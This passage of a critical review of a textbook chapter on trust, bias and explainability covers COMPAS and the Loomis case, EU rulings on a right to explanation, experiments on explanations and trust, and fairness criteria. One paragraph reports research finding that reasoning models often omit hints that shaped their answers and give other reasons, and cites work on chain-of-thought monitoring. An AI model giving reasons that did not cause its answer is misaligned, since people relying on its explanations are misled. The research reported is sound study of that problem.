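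The court also could not fall back on the testing that Weinberger's view would suggest, because Wisconsin had not yet validated COMPAS on its own population. A New York study found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met the usual standard but its violence scale did not. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, criticises the court for failing to protect Loomis's rights. A fairer complaint might be that the court allowed the score without an explanation or a local test, and relied on warnings to make up for the lack of both.

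### The European right to an explanation

Bartneck and colleagues write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people affected by an algorithmic decision a right to an explanation. Lawyers were still arguing about this right when the book was written.

In a 2017 article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that the GDPR created a right to explanation. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision, but does not mention explanation. Only recital 71 mentions it, and recitals, which set out a law's purposes, are not binding on their own. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that other articles entitle people to "meaningful information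 about the logic involved", and that this information is hardly meaningful unless it helps people use their rights.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since largely sided with Selbst and Powles. The first of its two rulings concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender that had made the decision didn't have this information, so she could not get an explanation from either company.

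The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by holding that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants whose score was too low. The agency that produces such a score therefore has to supply the meaningful information.

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), established how much information that is. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible.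 Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

This supports the chapter's view that publishing an algorithm does not explain it, but it also means that a full log would not count as an explanation. The CJEU was less accommodating of trade secrets than the chapter is. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. Austria could not keep its rule generally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

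The chapter is roughly right, but it states the law too broadly. The right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the SCHUFA ruling extended that category to include influential scores. The right may not apply where an official really weighs a score against other evidence. The GDPR would not have helped someone in Loomis's position anyway, because it does not cover criminal sentencing.

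Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, partly fills this gap. It applies to decisions that people or organisations base on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for credit scoring and for assessing the risk of reoffending. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it.

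The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended *Article 113* of the AI Act to postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it appears to apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it probably has little practical force until the classification rules apply. The GDPR may change too. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, the EU's institutions were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR after they had passed the AI changes.

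### Whether explanations bring trust

The purpose of a right to an explanation is to let people contest decisions, so the right can be worth having even if it makes nobody more trusting. The conclusion of chapter 4 also says that machines will need to be explicable if people are to trust them. It cites no experiments on this, but there are now many.

In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a positive but moderate correlation between explainability and trust. Angerschmid's group also found, in its survey on fairness, that adding explanations raised trust. These findings support a weaker claim than the chapter's, that explanation is one influence on trust. People also trust systems that explain nothing, as the participants in the fire evacuation did when they followed a robot that gave no reasons.

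The results are worse on whether explanations help people to trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the result. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

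Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a different problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they increased trust without improving what Lee and See call its calibration.

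Language models raise the same problem in a new form because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This change is close to the remedy in section 7.1.2 of the textbook, and it helped by conveying uncertainty without revealing how the model had reached its answer.

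These experiments give little support to the idea that explanations by themselves lead people to trust the right systems, and a persuasive explanation may make a bad system look trustworthy. However, the experiments used low-stakes tasks, and a patient or defendant may read an explanation more carefully than a paid volunteer.

The explanation may also be untrue. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this looks like the causal explanation that Bartneck and colleagues hoped research would one day provide. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In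 the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

Those models are now old, and the result doesn't make written reasoning useless. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that such reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. For easier tasks, the text may offer a justification that readers can check on its merits, but they cannot assume it describes what caused the answer. If a loan officer forwards such a text to a rejected applicant, the reasons in it may have had nothing to do with the rejection.

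## How other introductory books treat the same questions

Chapter 4 is twelve pages long, including its discussion questions and reading list, and its cases from credit, health care and the courts take up less than two pages. Springer published the book in a series of short volumes of 50 to 125 pages, and Bartneck and colleagues wrote it for readers without technical, legal or philosophical training. The short format and intended readership excuse some of the chapter's gaps, but other introductions show that it could have filled several of them in the same space.

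Bartneck is also first author of *Human–Robot Interaction*, a textbook written with Belpaeme and four others for students who want to design robots and study how people respond to them. The second edition (2024) devotes about ten of its roughly 260 pages to ethics. This book also began with a book sprint, in New Zealand in January 2018, but the group then spent another year and a half on the text.

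Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote *AI Ethics* (2020) for general readers. The book has 16 pages on responsibility and explanation and 20 on bias and the future of work, according to the contents list in CommBox's catalogue entry.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) is a whole textbook on the subject of those two pages in chapter 4. It grew out of courses that the three taught in 2017 at Cornell, Berkeley and Princeton (Barocas et al., *About the book*). They hope to reach concerned citizens as well as engineers and ethicists, but they expect readers to know some computer science and basic statistics. De Pin (2026) nevertheless calls the book accessible in a review, *S. Barocas, M. Hardt and A. Narayanan. Fairness and Machine Learning*.

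| | Trust | Bias | Conflict between fairness measures | Purpose of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 4 | Adopts Lee and See's definition | No definition; cases of systems that disadvantage a group | Quotes the result without a proof | People can understand a decision, and someone answers for it |
| *Human–Robot Interaction* | No index entry; over-trust comes up in an exercise | Prejudice in designers and users, and narrow samples in research | Not a topic of its ethics section | Not a topic of its ethics section |
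| *AI Ethics* | No chapter on it | Decisions that are unjust or unfair to individuals or groups | Contrasts two ideas of justice | Humans can answer for decisions they make with AI |
| *Fairness and Machine Learning* | No chapter on it | Disparities that arise in society, measurement, models and action | Proves it | People can challenge and correct decisions |

### Trust and principles

Chapter 4 is unusual in starting from trust. This suits authors who link ethics to sales, because customers have to decide whether to rely on a product. Barocas and colleagues write mainly about people affected by someone else's use of a system, such as loan applicants and defendants. They ask whether the system treats these people fairly, whatever they think of it.

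Bartneck's other textbook comes closer to this view than chapter 4 does. Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues point out, in one sentence, that the managers who buy a robot may not be the factory workers who have to use it. This is the main difficulty for chapter 4's argument from business incentives.

Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues also use the term "over-trust", but only in an exercise. Chapter 4 doesn't use it at all. In the exercise, students watch a talk by the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who thinks people often trust robots too much, and then explain how emotional attachment and preconceived ideas about advanced technology can lead to good and bad outcomes. The book's index has no entry for trust, so a student who skips the exercises could easily miss the idea.

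The same book reports a meta-analysis which found that people's attitudes to robots are neutral or mildly positive on average. Friederike Eyssel, one of the book's authors, and Julia Stapels suspect that many apparently neutral people are ambivalent, meaning they judge robots positively and negatively at once. If they are right and trust is defined as an attitude, a middling score on a trust questionnaire could come from someone who has no opinion or from someone who is torn, and the two might react very differently to a robot's first mistake. Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues call for research into how to change attitudes so that society accepts robots more readily. They treat acceptance as a goal, as chapter 4 does, although some of the doubts may be justified.

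Coeckelbergh discusses policy proposals and their principles in the tenth of his twelve chapters, after the philosophical problems. Grácio (2024), in *Destaques*, quotes his remark that AI ethics policies are "remarkably similar" despite cultural differences. If so, it matters less that Bartneck and colleagues adopt the AI4People list in chapter 4 without defending it, since another list would have looked much the same. Applying the principles is harder, and in his article *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, Coeckelbergh describes turning them into concrete measures as one of the main difficulties for regulators. Chapter 4 leaves some of that work to readers, asking them to think of ways to put explicability into practice and to explain a decision to different people.

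### Biased people and biased systems

Bartneck's two textbooks use the word "bias" differently. Chapter 4 of *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* is about systems that treat people unfairly, while the bias discussed in *Human–Robot Interaction* is mostly that of people who apply their prejudices about each other to machines.

In one experiment, Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt showed German participants a picture of the same robot with different names and countries of production. The participants preferred the robot that seemed to come from their own group and even rated its design more highly. Bartneck and others adapted a task in which people must decide quickly whether to shoot someone in a photograph. In earlier studies, participants had been faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and slower to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black. Bartneck's group replaced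 the people in the photographs with light and dark robots and found a similar pattern.

These studies are of little help in judging whether a credit system is fair, but the book's remarks on research samples matter for chapter 4. According to Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, studies of robots rely heavily on participants from rich Western countries, and a review of conference papers from 2006 to 2021 found that men were overrepresented. A finding about what makes people trust a robot may therefore apply only to some people. Chapter 4 mentions that culture affects trust, but it reports that performance and reliability are important without noting that this may not hold for everyone.

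Coeckelbergh's use of "bias" is closer to the chapter's. In a passage that Grácio includes, he writes that bias arises when decisions are "unjust or unfair to particular individuals or groups". He adds that older AI, such as an expert system with a decision tree, can also be biased, and that people make choices at every stage, from framing the problem to acting on the result. The definition is one sentence long, so chapter 4 had room for a similar one, though Coeckelbergh's leaves open what counts as unfair.

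The introduction by Barocas and colleagues follows bias through what they call the machine learning loop, which runs from society through measurement, models and action and back to society. Applied to the bank in chapter 4 that knows each applicant's neighbourhood, the loop might go like this:

1. **Society:** employers discriminate against the residents of one district, who therefore have less money.
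2. **Measurement:** the bank records their missed payments but not the reasons for them.
3. **Model:** the system learns that an address in the district predicts missed payments.
4. **Action:** the bank refuses applicants from the district, including people who would have repaid.
5. **Feedback:** those people never get a loan, so the bank's records never show that it was wrong about them.

Chapter 4 has material for the early stages but nothing on feedback. This omission matters because feedback makes it harder to follow the advice that data should reflect "what is the case". After the bank acts on its predictions, its new data partly reflect its own decisions.

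### Proving that fairness measures conflict

Chapter 4 quotes Chouldechova's theorem on error rates and moves on. Barocas and colleagues derive a more general set of results. As *The Fairness Field Guide* explains, most proposed measures depend only on how three things occur together: a person's group, the actual outcome and the system's prediction. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three criteria, which here are applied to ProPublica's counts for COMPAS:

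- **Independence** requires the system to give a high-risk label to the same share of every group. COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants higher risk.
- **Separation** requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. COMPAS was far from meeting it.
- **Sufficiency** requires each label to mean the same in every group. COMPAS came fairly close, for low-risk labels as well as high-risk ones: among people with a low-risk label, 35% of Black and 29% of White defendants were arrested again.

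Predictive parity is the half of sufficiency that concerns high-risk labels. Chouldechova's theorem therefore describes a conflict between separation and sufficiency. Independence conflicts with sufficiency as well, and the proof is even shorter than hers:

1. Suppose the system labels the same share *s* of every group high risk, as independence requires.
2. Suppose also that in every group a share *h* of the people with a high-risk label reoffend, and a share *l* of the people with a low-risk label, as sufficiency requires.
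3. The base rate of every group is then *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *l*.
4. All three numbers are the same for every group, so the base rates must be the same too.

For example, if *s* is 40%, *h* is 60% and *l* is 20%, every group has a base rate of 36%. If one group's base rate is 50% and another's is 20%, no tool can meet both criteria.

Independence and separation also conflict when base rates differ, unless the predictions are useless, as when a tool labels everybody low risk. A tool that is never wrong meets both separation and sufficiency. Real tools are neither useless nor perfect, so whoever uses one has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

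Following this proof requires only an understanding of percentages, so the chapter's intended audience is not a good reason to leave it out. Without a proof, readers may think the dispute over COMPAS is a disagreement between statisticians that better software might settle. The chapter's reading list recommends the AI4People paper and a book on teaching robots right from wrong, but nothing devoted to measures of fairness.

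The three criteria have a serious limit, because applying them means accepting the recorded outcome as given. The health-care algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so it came close to satisfying sufficiency for cost but fell far short for illness. Barocas and colleagues address this by treating measurement as a separate source of bias. Coeckelbergh asks, without using formulas, whether justice should be blind and impartial or should favour people who are already disadvantaged. A bank choosing between independence and sufficiency faces a version of his question, which it can't settle by calculation.

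### Who owes an explanation

Chapter 4 ties explicability to trust, whereas Coeckelbergh ties it to responsibility. He develops the argument in Coeckelbergh (2019), *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, and in the eighth chapter of his book. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Only humans can be responsible for a decision.
2. Following Aristotle, people are responsible for what they do if they control it and know what they are doing.
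3. People who use a system that they cannot explain do not fully know what they are doing.
4. The people whom the decision affects may demand reasons from whoever is responsible.
5. So anyone who makes decisions with AI should be able to answer the question "Why?"

This has an advantage over the chapter's account because a person has to give the answer, and a log file is not enough. It also entitles the affected person to an explanation, whether or not the explanation increases anyone's trust.

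Step 3 is the doubtful one because doctors who prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked still knew a good deal about what they were doing. Coeckelbergh asks only that humans be able to answer "as much as possible", which leaves open how much is enough. He also concedes that people sometimes respond to ethical problems in ways they cannot fully justify.

His opening chapter refers to a case that shows why the answer matters. ProPublica reported that Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower in Wisconsin, had agreed to a plea deal under which the prosecutor recommended a year in jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison. At a later hearing the judge cut this to 18 months and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given that sentence in the first place. By his own estimate, the scores had added six months to the sentence, whereas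 the trial judge in the Loomis case said the score had made no difference.

Barocas and colleagues connect explanation with the legitimacy of decisions and group it with other protections against arbitrary treatment, such as the chance to contest a decision and have it corrected. On this view, an explanation must be good enough to act on, which is close to what the Court of Justice of the European Union now requires.

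Engineers can also avoid part of the problem by choosing a different kind of system. In *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), edited by Nathalie Smuha, different specialists cover AI, ethics and fairness. In the first chapter of Part I, Wannes Meert, Tinne De Laet and Luc De Raedt distinguish machine learning, which finds patterns in data, from machine reasoning, which draws conclusions from written or learned knowledge. A payroll program might apply the tax rules directly, and its designers would gain nothing by having it guess them from old tax returns. The three call machine reasoning "inherently explainable" because such a program can list the rules behind each result.

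Chapter 4 would have benefited from this distinction. Bartneck and colleagues discuss explanation mainly as a problem for neural networks, although a rule-based system suits the narrow tasks with clear law that they have in mind. A list of rules explains a decision without justifying it, and the rules can be biased too, as Coeckelbergh's example of the expert system suggests. A very long chain of rules may also mean little to the person affected by the decision.

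### The index and a review

The index of Bartneck and colleagues' textbook is little help in finding its material on bias. It has entries for "Trust" and "Creditworthiness" but none for bias, fairness or COMPAS. The entry for "Discrimination" leads to the chapter on weapons, where the word means distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and omits the section "Auto Insurance Discrimination", 26 pages earlier. The publisher's description lists "biased algorithms" as one of the book's application areas, along with autonomous vehicles and weapons, although no chapter has that title.

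Højme (2026), of the University of Warsaw's Center for Bioethics and Biolaw, reviewed the book in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI (Five Years Later)*. He recommends it to laypeople, students and scholars who want a concise introduction, but he thinks it needs a revision. He most sharply criticizes the statement that robotic replacement parts raise no ethical dilemma when they only restore a lost function, which bioethicists had disputed for years. Chapter 4 has a similar fault where it presents the right to an explanation as settled law.

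Højme names five areas that most need new material: persuasive AI, health care, autonomous vehicles, military uses and labour. He does not include chapter 4, though he says his list is not exhaustive. His choice may partly reflect his field, since several of his suggestions concern brain implants and mental privacy. Under labour, he does ask for more on algorithmic bias, for example in hiring, which chapter 4 does not discuss. The European rulings on explanation alone would justify updating the chapter.
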